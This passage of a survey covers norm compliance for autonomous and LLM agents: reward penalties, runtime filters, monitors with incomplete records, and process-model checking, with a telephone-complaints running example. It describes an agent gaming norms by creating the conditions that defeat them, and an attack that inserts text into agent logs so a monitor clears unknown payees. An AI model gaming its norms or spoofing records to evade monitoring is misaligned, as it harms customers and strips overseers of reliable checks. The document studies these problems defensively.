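Neufeld therefore also used SPINdle during training. Whenever SPINdle proves that the chosen action is forbidden in the current state, the agent receives a penalty of 1. The agent learns to predict future penalties separately from future points, and either combines the two predictions in a weighted sum or puts compliance first and uses points to break ties. Neufeld proved that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies are best at avoiding violations, because a larger penalty multiplies every total by the same factor. A designer who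 uses the weighted sum still has to give compliance enough weight.

Neufeld tested this on a small grid with one ghost, using 9,000 training games and 1,000 test games. Both ways of combining the predictions gave the same results:

| Trained with penalties | Filter during the test | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| no | yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
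| yes | no | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| yes | yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The filter alone stopped every violation but badly damaged the agent's play, because the policy kept planning moves that the filter then removed. With training alone, the agent ate 142 ghosts in 1,000 games, which would be too many violations for any norm that protects people. Combining the two gave the best results on this grid. In a larger maze, the methods differed little, except that the agent that put compliance first stood still all game because it could not violate anything from its starting position.

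Training also has drawbacks that the filter lacks. The agent must be retrained whenever the norms change, and it can learn only distinctions that its inputs contain. When Neufeld permitted eating blue ghosts in the larger maze, the filter applied the permission immediately, but the trained agent kept avoiding ghosts of both colours because its inputs did not include colour.

In this method, SPINdle returns only yes or no, so two forbidden actions receive the same penalty even if one of them would make amends. A complaints agent trained this way might never learn that paying Ana 20 dollars is better than doing nothing. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) therefore counts the violations each action causes. It also replaces repeated calls to the prover with a precomputed "normative filter", which greatly shortens training. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement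 Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) also trains agents to minimise penalties, and covers exceptions and obligations that involve time.

### Several advisors, and an agent that games the norms

All these systems enforce a single set of norms written by hand. Alcaraz's (2026) doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, presents an architecture called π-NoCCHIO. It instead gives each stakeholder an advisor, and the stakeholders could include the user, the manufacturer and the police. The advisors exchange arguments about whether a norm applies in the present context. One argument may defeat the norm, and another may defeat that argument and restore the norm. The outcome guides the agent's training. A separate algorithm extracts the arguments from data, which reduces the work of writing them by hand.

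The thesis also identifies a problem it calls norm avoidance, where an agent learns to game the norms. In some test scenarios, the agent can itself create the condition that defeats a norm. The complaints agent could defeat N2 by closing Ana's complaint or recording a suspicion of fraud, and then send her bill to the debt collector. A filter that checked only the current state would approve the referral. Alcaraz proposes changes to the learning method to discourage this. A simpler precaution would be for the telephone company to stop the agent from editing the facts its permissions depend on, for instance by having a person confirm any suspicion of fraud.

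### SLEEC@run.time

Filters remove forbidden actions. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, present a system that can also start required ones. SLEEC stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules. SLEEC@run.time keeps these rules as an executable model that runs beside a robot:

1. A monitor translates sensor data into conditions such as "the patient is not exercising".
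2. When a condition changes, an enforcer runs the model and derives the obligations now in force.
3. An executor turns each obligation into tasks for the robot, which override whatever it had planned.

The developers can load a revised set of rules while the robot is working. Their main example is a care robot for diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre, with nine rules. One of them governs training sessions:

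- If the patient is not exercising, show the next exercise after 1 minute,
- unless the patient did too few repetitions, in which case encourage the patient,
- unless the robot has already done so, in which case ask how the patient wants to continue,
- unless the exercises have caused a physical problem, in which case suspend the session and alert a nurse.

Each exception applies only if all the earlier ones hold. A patient who finishes every repetition and then reports pain would therefore get the next exercise a minute later. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid needless interruptions, and they leave severe problems to the robot's ordinary program. Even so, this is a risky way to write a safety rule. In defeasible logic, a rule about pain could outrank the others.

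In the evaluation, the system derived the expected obligations in all 750 test cases, which used random conditions. On average, an obligation reached the robot 76.1 milliseconds after conditions changed, and the slowest took 104 milliseconds. Running the rules took only 1.68 milliseconds of the average. In further tests with 110 artificial rule sets, the largest with 1,200 clauses, the time needed to run the rules grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, which is not a problem for a set as small as the care robot's.

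The perfect score shows that the program applies its rules as written, but not that the rules are right, because the expected answers came from the same rules and the tests simulated the sensor readings. To check the rules themselves, the researchers interviewed four experts, who suggested corrections and an additional rule. All four were computing academics who had published on SLEEC rules, so the interviews included no nurses or patients. A demonstration on a real humanoid robot covered only the exercise rule.

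### When is blocking worth it?

The Pac-Man results support blocking where the norm is narrow and the harm is hard to undo. One extra rule, a simple ban, prevented almost all the violations and left the win rate unchanged. The agent never violated the two broadest sets of norms, but it played very badly under them. A company that counted only violations would rate those sets above the simple ban, so it should also measure how much of its work the agent still completes.

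Blocking also depends on how well the rule-writer foresees the situations the agent will meet. In *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (2026), a firefighting drone must fly home instead of sounding its alarm if a person is nearby, unless the temperature is above 35 degrees Celsius, because heat is used as a sign of fire. On a hot summer day, this duty would lapse even without a fire.

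The procedure for choosing the least bad action does not help with a missing exception, because it starts only when every action is forbidden. The driverless taxi with a sick passenger can always comply by driving at the speed limit, so the supervisor would never let it go faster. Enforcement, by contrast, leaves room for a waiver.

For a company's own software, losing autonomy mainly means performing worse, as the filter's results on the small grid showed. Training the software with the norms can recover much of the lost performance.

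N2 is a good candidate for blocking, provided that a person can release the block and record the reason.

N1 forbids no action, so the filter has nothing to remove on Tuesday, when Ana's complaint from Monday is still unanswered. The company could add a rule that obliges the agent to acknowledge the complaint in the last hour before the deadline. In Neufeld's version of the supervisor, an obligation to take one action forbids all the others, so the agent's only remaining option would be to acknowledge the complaint. The Pac-Man agent has to choose an action at every step, even if only to stand still, but removing options does not make a software agent act if it has crashed or is waiting for another program. An agent that can do only one thing at a time will also miss one of the deadlines if two complaints fall due at the same moment.

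SLEEC@run.time is better suited to N1 because it can start an action, and its notation even has a place for the 20 dollars:

```
IF    a complaint has arrived by email
THEN  acknowledge it  WITHIN 2 working days
      OTHERWISE credit the customer 20 dollars
```

However, the prototype on the humanoid robot does not yet implement time limits, and the executor depends on the agent's own software to carry out each task. If the mail server is down on Wednesday night, Ana gets no acknowledgement, so the company still needs a monitor to detect the missed deadline.

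## What can a monitor miss?

If the agent acknowledges Ana's complaint on Tuesday but the monitor never reports the message, the reasoner will record a violation of N1 on Thursday and derive a credit of 20 dollars. The verdict is false even though the reasoner applied both rules correctly, because the monitoring loop treats an unreported event as one that never happened.

An agent may act where no monitor can observe it, or a monitor may record the action without a detail needed to check the norm. Monitors also cost money, so a company may be unable to put them everywhere. For some norms, no finite record, however detailed, is enough to establish whether the agent complied.

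### Verdicts from an incomplete record

*Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout, 2013) describes a monitor by which runs it cannot tell apart. If *r* is the run that took place, *m*(*r*) is the set of runs the monitor cannot rule out. The monitor detects a violation if every run in *m*(*r*) violates the norm, and compliance if every run complies. If the set contains both kinds, the monitor detects neither.

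A monitor is sound for a norm if every violation it detects is real, complete if it detects every real violation, and sufficient if it is both. It is guaranteed to be sound if *m*(*r*) always includes the actual run, but a faulty camera might cause *m*(*r*) to leave that run out. Completeness is harder to achieve, because the monitor can't detect a violation if even one run in *m*(*r*) complies with the norm.

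Two monitors can be sufficient together even if neither is sufficient alone. Suppose a norm requires the company to answer each complaint by email or by telephone, but not both. The mail log shows whether the agent sent an email, and the telephone log shows whether it called. Neither log alone can establish a violation, but a program that keeps only the runs consistent with both can determine whether the agent emailed, called, did both or did neither. According to Dastani and colleagues, proving that a monitor is sufficient for a norm has the same upper bound on computational complexity as model checking in linear temporal logic. A company with a model of its agent could therefore look for gaps in its monitoring before deployment.

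*Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) shows that gaps in monitoring affect obligations and prohibitions in opposite ways. If the monitor observes an agent performing a required act, the obligation is fulfilled, whatever else the monitor missed. It can declare the obligation violated only if it has established what every agent did. For a prohibition, one observed act proves a violation, but only a complete record proves compliance. An auditor can therefore use a log with gaps to show that the complaints agent met N1 or broke N2, but not that it broke N1 or complied with N2. Finding no debt-collection steps in such a log does not prove that there were none.

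### Working out what nobody saw

Criado and Such reduce the number of unknown verdicts by inferring some of the missing actions from their effects. In their example, three robots work in six offices, *a* to *f*, and a norm forbids any robot to move into an office that another robot occupies. Cameras cover only the corridors between *a* and *b*, *b* and *c*, and *b* and *f*.

| Robot | Starts in | First move | Second move |
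|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | *a* | to *b*, on camera | to *c*, on camera |
| r2 | *d* | to *a*, unseen | to *e*, unseen |
| r3 | *e* | to *a*, unseen | to *b*, on camera |

Both r2 and r3 break the norm on their first move, because r1 is still in *a* when they set off. The cameras record neither move, but the monitor can work out what happened:

1. A camera sees r3 leave *a* on its second move, so r3 must have been in *a* after its first.
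2. From *e*, r3 could have gone to *a*, *d* or *f*. Only *a* fits, so the monitor adds this move to its record and identifies a violation.
3. From *d*, r2 could have gone only to *a* or *e*. Other robots occupied both offices, so r2 broke the norm either way.

Criado and Such offer two procedures. Full reconstruction tries every combination of moves that the unobserved robots could have made, and accepts a move only if it appears in every combination that fits the evidence. In the example, this finds r3's move but not r2's. The computation can grow exponentially, so full reconstruction is practical only for small systems. Approximate reconstruction lists each robot's possible moves separately. If only one is possible, the monitor adds it to the record. If several are possible and all are forbidden, the monitor reports a violation without knowing which move the robot made, which is how it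 detects r2's violation.

Criado and Such simulated up to 250 robots in up to 500 offices. They also tested randomly generated actions and norms, including obligations. The table shows the percentage of violations and fulfilments that a monitor detected without reconstruction and then with the approximate procedure:

| Share of corridors or actions observed | Robots: violations | Random norms: violations | Random norms: fulfilments |
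|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 → 23 | 18 → 56 | 18 → 53 |
| 40% | 31 → 52 | 35 → 68 | 35 → 66 |
| 60% | 55 → 81 | 49 → 72 | 50 → 75 |
| 80% | 78 → 95 | 65 → 80 | 66 → 82 |

In smaller random tests, a monitor that observed 40 percent of actions detected 56 percent of violations with full reconstruction, 45 percent with the approximate procedure and 32 percent without reconstruction.

These gains depend on strong assumptions. The monitor must be given the possible actions and their effects, and nothing except the agents may change the state. The robots also have to move at every step. If r2 could have stayed in *d*, the monitor could not have concluded that r2 broke the norm. The random tests avoid this problem by always showing the monitor which agents are idle.

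The reasoning about r2 will seldom apply to the complaints inbox, because a software agent can usually wait. The reasoning about r3 is more useful. If a bill's status changes to "with debt collector" and only the complaints agent can make that change, the reasoner can infer that the agent referred the bill, even if nobody logged the referral.

### Norms that no finite record can settle

In a system that runs indefinitely, a monitor can never detect a violation of a duty that has no deadline, because the agent could still fulfil it later. If the duty applies to every complaint the agent receives, the monitor cannot confirm compliance either, because another complaint may arrive. A deadline makes violations detectable, but the monitor still cannot confirm that the agent will fulfil the duty for every future complaint.

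The company still owes Ana a late acknowledgement, which has no deadline of its own. Unless the company sets a deadline or closes the case, no log can show that it has violated this duty.

*Decentralized Runtime Norm Enforcement* (Testerink, 2017) specifies the norms whose violations a monitor can detect at run time, and verifies that the proposed monitors detect all violations of those norms. Norm-writers would benefit from testing whether a norm belongs to this class, since one that doesn't needs rewriting before anyone builds a monitor for it.

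### Monitoring on a budget

*Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems* (Criado, 2018) considers which monitors to install when the budget cannot cover them all. In its smart home example, three norms forbid the residents to raise the thermostat, to lower it, or to open the window while the air conditioner is on. A monitor for the air conditioner and thermostat costs 5 units and a window monitor costs 1, so the budget of 5 covers either monitor but not both.

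The cheap window monitor cannot check any of the three norms by itself, because it records that somebody opened the window but not whether the air conditioner was on. The expensive monitor can check two. Criado's program scores each set of monitors by adding up the share of each norm's elements that the set can observe. The expensive monitor scores 1 + 1 + 2/3 and the window monitor scores 1/3, so the program selects the expensive one.

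Finding the best set of monitors is computationally infeasible for large problems, so the program builds two sets, adding one monitor at a time, and keeps the better one. It chooses monitors by score for the first set and by score per unit of cost for the second. In simulations small enough to find the optimal set, this method detected 89 percent of the violations and fulfilments that the optimal set detected. *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments* (Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi) studies the same kind of placement problem.

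The telephone company would repeat the window monitor's mistake if it logged every referral to a debt collector but not whether a complaint was open at the time.

### Checking a weaker norm

If better monitors are too expensive, the organisation can replace the original, or "ideal", norm with one that its existing monitor can check perfectly. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) shows how a program can find the replacement that leaves the fewest violations of the original norm undetected.

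In one example, the speed limit on a stretch of road is 60 miles per hour, and cars travel at 60, 70 or 80. A speed camera can detect only whether a car is going faster than 70. It detects a violation at 80, but it cannot distinguish 60 from 70, so the verdict for both speeds is undefined. The camera could enforce a limit of 70 perfectly, but it would then miss every driver who does 70. In another example, a university requires lecturers to give students proper feedback. Software cannot easily judge the quality of the feedback, but it can check that the message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text for each part of the assessment.

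For N1, the company might check only that some reply went to the customer within two working days. An empty email would pass.

Alechina and colleagues argue that agents need to know which norms the system can enforce, so that they can decide rationally whether to comply. That suits an open marketplace with independent agents. A company has less reason to tell its own agent that an empty email would pass the check, and should probably keep the original norm in the agent's instructions. Criado and Such object that in many settings, such as contracts and laws, nobody can adapt the norm to the monitor. For example, the telephone company can't change ACMA's requirements to fit what its software checks, though it can change the checks.

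### Dividing the work between monitors

N2 concerns complaints and debt collection, and different computer systems may record each. A central monitor could collect both sets of events, but if it failed, all checking would stop. Testerink adds that rules on sensitive data may forbid gathering all the data in one place, as happens between government departments. In decentralised monitoring, each monitor processes its own events and shares only what the others need and are allowed to receive.

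One technique, called progression, rewrites the norm after each state as what remains to be done. After a working day without a reply, "acknowledge within two days" becomes "acknowledge within one day". The monitors then have to exchange messages to evaluate norms that involve several systems. Dastani and colleagues note that this adds network traffic and coordination work, and that the monitors may detect violations late.

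It also introduces new ways to reach a false verdict. *On the Monitoring of Decentralized Specifications* (2018) assumes that no monitor sends false information, that every message eventually arrives, and that all components share a logical clock. Suppose the billing system's clock is ten minutes slow. If the agent lawfully refers a bill five minutes after closing the complaint, the billing log will place the referral five minutes before the closure, and the reasoner will report a violation of N2 that never occurred.

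### Replaying the runs of language-model agents

Missing information is also a problem in benchmarks for the security of language-model agents. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs from three such benchmarks without running any agent. They wrote their rules in metric first-order temporal logic, which extends temporal logic with time limits and with variables for data such as the payee of a transfer. An existing program called MonPoly can monitor such rules.

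The study began with five general rules, each requiring some form of approval before one kind of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a setting or device. A script used keywords in the tools' names to decide which calls belonged to each kind and which counted as approvals.

| Benchmark | Contents | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
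|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | runs of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, some with hostile instructions in the material it reads | 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks | 29.3% of 123 |
| STAC | sequences of innocent-looking tool calls that end in harm | 71.8% of 483 | the benchmark has none |
| R-Judge | records labelled safe or unsafe | 23.6% of 301 | 16.3% of 270 |

The low figure for R-Judge is unsurprising because most of its unsafe cases involve harmful content, such as bad advice, which can't be detected from the sequence of actions.

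These rules flag 29.3 percent of harmless runs, too many for automatic blocking, and Kekatos and colleagues recommend them only for selecting runs for human review. They attribute this more to the records than to the logic. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an approval, so a rule that requires one flags every risky action. A list of forbidden keywords would give the same verdicts. On the STAC data, MonPoly and three other monitors flagged the same 347 sequences, so a better monitor would not have helped.

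More specific rules did better where the records contained the necessary details. One rule flags a transfer only if the payee has not appeared earlier in the account data. On the banking tasks, this reduced the share of harmless runs flagged from 44 to 24 percent, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2 to 70 percent. There were only 25 harmless banking runs, but the pattern held across 700 harmless banking runs from many models, where the specific rule removed a false alarm in 75 runs and added none. Most policy engines for language-model agents check each call separately, so they cannot tell new payees from earlier ones without extra code to remember them.

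A rule that relies on the record is also vulnerable to anyone who can write to that record. In one test, an inserted line of text made an unknown payee look familiar, and the rule then cleared 94 percent of the banking runs it had previously flagged. A similar rule for email recipients cleared 99 percent. Accepting only details returned by a lookup that the agent itself had made stopped this attack without reducing detection, though an attacker who controlled the source of the lookup could still deceive the monitor. The two versions of the rule gave identical results on ordinary data, so a company that tested only with honest inputs would not notice the weakness.

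None of the three benchmarks records real times, so the researchers had to write their own logs to test rules with time limits. One rule allows an export of data only if consent is less than 24 hours old:

```
violation:  export(o) AND NOT ONCE[0,24] consent(o)
```

MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same action at 48 hours. This shows what the logic can express, but not how well such rules would work in practice.

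Kekatos and colleagues propose that benchmarks record twelve fields for each event, including its time, source, recipient and approval, and the state before and after. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and never has a chance to approve anything, so extra fields would not be enough. In 52.5 percent of 1,980 runs of τ-bench, a benchmark of conversations with customers, the user approved a change before the agent made it. But τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so the researchers could not use it to measure detection.

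### A complaint without an arrival time

The complaints agent's log could have the same defect. Suppose it contains an entry for Ana's email but not the time the email arrived, and the agent acknowledges it on a Thursday. N1 allows two working days from receipt, so the verdict depends on what else the log contains:

| Other evidence | Possible day of arrival | Verdict on N1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | any day up to Thursday | undefined |
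| the agent opened a complaint file on Monday | Monday or earlier | violated |
| the agent opened a complaint file on Tuesday | Tuesday or earlier | undefined |
| Ana disputes a bill that the company issued on Tuesday | Tuesday to Thursday | fulfilled |

The reasoner can prove a violation using only a time by which the email must have arrived, and almost any later event in the case provides one. To prove that the agent met the deadline, it needs a time before which the email could not have arrived, which is much rarer. Without one, even a reply sent seconds after the agent opened the file doesn't prove that the agent met the deadline, since the email might have been in the inbox for a week.

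The reasoner also can't return "pending", because while a complaint is unanswered, it cannot rule out that the deadline has already passed. The gap affects N3 as well. Even when a violation is certain, its timing may be unknown, so the reasoner cannot determine when the five days for paying the credit began.

The mail server normally records when each email arrives, so the company can fill the gap by copying that time into the log. Using the time at which the agent opened the email would also make every verdict definite, but an agent that left its emails unopened for a week could then have a perfect record.

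## How is a process model checked against norms before deployment?

A checker that runs before deployment tests traces generated from a model, so it needs no monitor. Its results can be wrong if the model contains a mistake, but they aren't affected by gaps in the observed data, such as a lost email or a missing arrival time.

Governatori and Sadiq (2009), in *The Journey to Business Process Compliance*, treat compliance as consistency between the rules inside a business process and the rules that regulate it. Their method, compliance by design, makes this comparison before the process goes into use. Governatori's checker, Regorous, implements the method and takes three inputs:

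- a process model, usually drawn in the standard language BPMN (Business Process Model and Notation)
- annotations that specify the effects of each task
- the norms, written as rules in defeasible deontic logic

A diagram contains only names and arrows, so without annotations a program cannot determine that a task named "Hand over to Smith & Partners" is a debt-collection step.

### A complaints process with five tasks

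Suppose the telephone company draws this process for disputed bills:

```
Receive → Acknowledge → is the bill correct?
    no:   Correct the bill and close the complaint
    yes:  Close the complaint
          Refer the bill to a debt collector
          (both in parallel, in either order)
```

An analyst then annotates the tasks:

| Task | Effects |
|---|---|
| Receive | open, ¬ack, ¬collect |
| Acknowledge | ack |
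| Correct and close | ¬open |
| Close | ¬open |
| Refer | collect |

An effect holds until a later task changes it, so each effect should describe a lasting condition. In this model, "collect" means that the bill is with a debt collector.

While a complaint is open, N1 requires ack at some point and N2 requires ¬collect throughout. Closing the complaint ends both obligations. The rule set must include this, because Regorous carries obligations forward from task to task and would otherwise count every later referral as a violation of N2.

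Regorous checks the model as follows:

1. It generates one trace.
2. It takes the next task and adds its effects to the state. If a new effect contradicts an old one, the new one replaces it.
3. It passes the state to the reasoner, SPINdle, which derives the obligations that enter into force.
4. It adds these to the obligations carried over from the previous task.
5. It marks each obligation as fulfilled, violated or pending, and looks for compensation for any violation.
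6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until the trace ends, and then starts on the next trace.

The complaints process has three traces, which share their first two tasks:

| Trace | Task | State after the task | N1 | N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Receive | open, ¬ack, ¬collect | pending | pending |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Acknowledge | open, ack, ¬collect | fulfilled | pending |
| 1 | Correct and close | ¬open, ack, ¬collect | fulfilled | fulfilled |
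| 2 | Close | ¬open, ack, ¬collect | fulfilled | fulfilled |
| 2 | Refer | ¬open, ack, collect | fulfilled | fulfilled |
| 3 | Refer | open, ack, collect | fulfilled | violated |
| 3 | Close | ¬open, ack, collect | fulfilled | violated |

In trace 3, the company refers the bill while the complaint is still open. The rules provide no way to compensate for this violation, so the trace does not comply. Traces 2 and 3 contain the same tasks and end in the same state, so a test of the outcome alone would pass both. In live operation, the fault might appear only on days when the billing system was faster than the complaints system.

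Regorous reports the traces, tasks, rules and obligations involved in each problem. Here, the company could redraw the diagram so that Refer always follows Close, which would remove Trace 3 and allow the model to pass.

The verdict on N1 covers only the order of events, because this model has no clock. The check can show that the acknowledgement comes before the complaint closes, but not that it comes within two working days. To test the deadline, the analyst would have to add it to the diagram as an event that can occur before or after the acknowledgement.

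The number of traces depends on how the branches are arranged as well as on the number of tasks. *Proving Regulatory Compliance* (2021) lists the traces of a four-task process with a choice inside a parallel branch. The process has four traces, because either option can come before or after the task in the other branch.

### Full, partial, strong and weak compliance

A model is fully compliant if every trace complies and partially compliant if at least one does. The five-task model is only partially compliant, so a legal way of doing the work exists and the company only has to exclude the non-compliant trace. If no trace complied, the company would have to redesign the process.

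A single trace is strongly compliant if it contains no violation, and weakly compliant if every violation it contains has been compensated. If the analyst adds the deadline to the diagram, along with a task that pays the 20-dollar credit, one possible trace is Receive, the passing of the deadline, payment of the credit, and then Acknowledge. This trace violates N1, but the credit compensates for the violation under N3, so the trace can be weakly compliant but not strongly compliant.

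Governatori uses "weakly compliant" in two senses in the same paper. In his formal definitions, it describes a trace with compensation for every violation. In his description of Regorous, it describes a process with at least one compliant trace. *A Short Introduction to the Regorous Compliance by Design Methodology* later defines such a process as "partially compliant", though it keeps the old wording in other passages. A company that confused the two senses could be badly misled. If every trace is weakly compliant in the formal sense, each customer gets either a prompt acknowledgement or 20 dollars, but if the process has only one compliant trace, most customers might get neither.

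The word "compliant" is also ambiguous. By the formal definition, a trace complies only if it violates no norm, but Regorous also accepts violations that have been compensated. A positive result therefore guarantees only weak compliance. The distinction hardly matters for the complaints chapter of the 2012 telecommunications code, where Governatori's team found only two compensations. It could matter a great deal to a company that writes many norms like N3, because Regorous could approve a process in which the company always answers late and then pays.

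### The telecommunications evaluation

Governatori's team tested Regorous on that chapter in May and June 2012. The chapter has about 100 paragraphs and uses about 120 defined terms. The team's 176 rules for it contain 223 atomic propositions, such as "the complaint is open".

Their industry partner had no formal process models, so the researchers created them with employees who knew the code but had never worked with process modelling. They modelled the existing processes first, and Regorous found several areas that would not comply with the new code. The company already knew about some of these, and its business analysts confirmed that the rest, which were new to them, were real problems.

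The researchers then corrected the processes and designed a few new ones that the code required. This produced six annotated models. Regorous checked five of them in seconds. The largest had 41 tasks and 12 decision points, and its longest path without loops had 22 tasks. Checking it took about 40 seconds on a laptop.

This is good evidence that the method can find real problems in a company. But the tool's developers ran the evaluation themselves, with one partner, on one chapter of one code. Governatori gives no count of the problems and no comparison with a lawyer's audit, so readers cannot tell from the study how many problems Regorous missed. Some of the benefit may also have come from writing the processes down for the first time.

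Governatori later reported successful pilot projects in banking, insurance and construction as well. He notes that Regorous goes through each loop only once. It could therefore miss a violation that depends on repetition. For example, if a rule allowed no more than three payment reminders, the violation would appear only on the fourth pass through the loop.

### Data protection in a hospital

Amantea, Robaldo and colleagues (2021), in *Semi-automated checking for regulatory compliance in e-Health*, used Regorous to check how a large hospital in Turin admits acutely ill patients for treatment at home. A case manager first talks to the doctor, the patient and the caregiver. If home care is suitable, the patient or caregiver signs several documents, including consent to the processing of personal data. The staff then register the patient.

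The researchers translated part of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law. In simplified notation, the main rules are:

```
r0:  ⇒ [OM] ¬process
r1:  consent ⇒ [P] process
r2:  consent ⇒ [OM] demonstrateConsent
r1 > r0
```

The first rule has no conditions, so it prohibits all processing of personal data by default. The second permits processing once the patient has consented, and it overrides the first. The third requires the hospital to be able to prove this consent at any time. [OM] marks a maintenance obligation and [P] a permission.

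Regorous classified the process as compliant when the researchers annotated the signing task with both "consent" and "process", but reported a violation of the default ban when they left out "consent". The program shows compliant processes in green, non-compliant ones in red, and warnings in orange. A warning can mean, for instance, that the required tasks exist but may be in the wrong order in some branch.

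The rule about proving consent is a maintenance obligation, which allows no gaps, but the evidence enters the hospital's archive only when staff register the patient, after the form is signed. The interval between signing and registration should therefore count as a violation. The hospital could treat the signed form itself as proof and annotate the signing task accordingly, but a lawyer should make that decision.

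Amantea and colleagues also consider a patient who withdraws consent while two branches of the process are running in parallel. The patient would probably tell the doctor or nurse but not the laboratory, which might continue to process the data. The modeler therefore has to show how notice of the withdrawal reaches every branch. The researchers treat withdrawal as if the patient had never consented. This is stricter than the GDPR, under which withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful.

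The rule set also permits processing that is necessary for a contract or to protect someone's life. Home-care admissions do not rely on these permissions, but other hospital processes do, so one rule set can serve them all. If the law changes, the legal department can edit the rules and recheck every process model to see which ones no longer comply. The logistics department can maintain the diagrams separately. The later development of Regorous took place at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The software described on CSIRO's *Business Process Compliance* page suits this division of work because it has one editor for rules and a separate program for designing processes.

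Amantea, Robaldo and colleagues (2022) give a longer account in *Business process modelling in healthcare and compliance management*. They first wrote the rules in LegalRuleML and then converted them for Regorous. They set each scenario by hand because the system was still in development. The study shows that Regorous can distinguish a lawful version of a task from an unlawful one, but it does not measure whether the hospital's admissions comply in practice.

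### Can the norms themselves be faulty?

If two norms conflict, a company can redraw its process many times without satisfying both. Looking for conflicts before checking any process would save this effort. *A Compliance Management Framework for Business Process Models* (Awad, 2010) presents a method for norms written in temporal logic. A program joins all the related formulas with "and" and builds an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that satisfy all of them. If the automaton accepts no runs, the norms conflict.

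On its own, this test is too lenient. It can accept runs that satisfy the formulas but make no sense, as Awad's examples show:

| Norms | Run that appears to satisfy both | Knowledge that excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| A foreigner must get health insurance before registering with the police, and must register before getting insurance | the person does neither, or completes both at the same instant | the situation each norm covers does arise; two tasks never finish at the same instant |
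| After payment, send the goods by DHL; after payment by a premium customer, send them by express | the company sends the goods twice | one kind of delivery excludes the other |
| When a case closes, its purchase request must be archived; when a case closes, the request must be accepted or rejected | the request is archived and accepted at once | a request has only one status at a time |

Some of this knowledge applies to every process, such as the assumption that two tasks never finish at the same instant. The rest has to come from someone who knows the business. For example, if nobody specifies that express delivery excludes DHL, the program will not detect the conflict.

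A defeasible reasoner needs the same information. Given only the two delivery rules, it would derive a duty to send the goods by DHL and another to send them by express, without flagging a conflict. If the company adds that one delivery excludes the other and ranks the rule for premium customers higher, the conflict disappears. Awad's formulas have no ranking, so somebody would have to rewrite the general rule to exclude premium customers.

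Awad also looks for redundant norms, which waste effort. In one of his examples, a bank may open an account only if the customer's risk is low, and must never open one if the risk is high. He proves that such rules are equivalent if "low" and "high" are contradictory, but his proof relies on "not high" meaning "low". If the bank also has a medium-risk category, only the first rule prevents it from opening an account for a medium-risk customer, so deleting that rule as redundant would remove a real requirement.

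Another possible fault is that a norm never applies because the process model never creates the situation it covers. The model then satisfies the norm trivially, and Awad recommends reporting this separately. In the original five-task model, for example, N3 never takes effect because the deadline never passes, so a positive verdict on N3 would not show whether the company pays its credits.

It is often harmless if a norm never applies to a particular process. The hospital's permission for life-saving treatment does not apply to home-care admissions but may be essential in the emergency department. A norm that applies to none of an organisation's processes deserves more attention, because it may be obsolete or an analyst may have forgotten to annotate the task that should trigger it. For example, the fraud exception to N2 would never apply if no task in any model could produce the effect "suspectedFraud".

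A duty can also be impossible to fulfil within a process. Suppose a norm requires task B to follow task A. If the model contains A but has no path from A to B, Awad's program immediately reports a violation. It uses model checking, which is slower, only if this search cannot settle the question. In the complaints process, an analyst might add the deadline to the diagram but forget the task that pays the credit. Every trace with a missed deadline would then violate N3 as well as N1, however well the agent performed its other tasks.

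### Generating a process from the rules

A company can also have a program derive the process from the norms. *Declarative approaches for Compliance by Design* (Olivieri, Governatori and colleagues, 2018) reserves the term "compliance by design" for this approach, because the resulting process needs no separate check. The program also needs rules about the organisation's goals and about its capabilities, which cover the tasks it can perform, what each task requires and what it achieves.

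In a small example, A leads to C, B leads to D, and C and D together lead to E. A and B do not depend on each other, so there are six possible traces, all ending with E. The program represents these as a diagram with two parallel branches, A-C and B-D, that join before E. It does not have to list each trace, just as the person who drew the complaints process did not list its three.

Different situations can require different processes, and merging them is difficult. Suppose the telephone company has two kinds of case, using the invented fraud exception from earlier:

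- If it suspects fraud, it reviews the bill and then refers it to a debt collector.
- In an ordinary dispute, it reviews the bill and then waits until the complaint is resolved.

Both processes include a review, so a simple program would merge them at that task and put a choice after it. The merged process would allow the company to refer a bill to a debt collector in an ordinary dispute, although neither original process allowed this. Olivieri and colleagues describe a solution that adds hidden steps to the model. These steps record the kind of case and leave only the permitted choice open after the review.

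That solution is part of a method that produces Petri nets, diagrams with a precise mathematical meaning. Another method works backwards from the organisation's goals and produces a BPMN diagram that shows where each norm affects the process, but it merges cases less thoroughly. Neither method can handle loops. This is a serious limitation for complaint handling, because a customer who rejects a proposed solution sends the case back to an earlier stage.

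The approach works only if a compliant process exists. *Compliant Business Process Design by Declarative Specifications* (Olivieri, Scannapieco and Cristani, 2013) starts from a case in which an agent can reach all its goals without violating any norm. *Compliance by Design*, Olivieri's doctoral thesis (2014), first determines whether such a course of action exists, then constructs the process. If none exists, the company learns that it must change its goals, its capabilities or the norms it can control.

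Ghanbari Ghooshchi, van Beest and colleagues (2021) extended the approach in *Synthesis of Regulation Compliant Business Processes*. They proved that their method generates correct processes, implemented it in a tool, found that it outperformed a well-known alternative, and applied it to a real process. They say that a diagram of everything the rules allow can also reveal inefficiencies in the rules.

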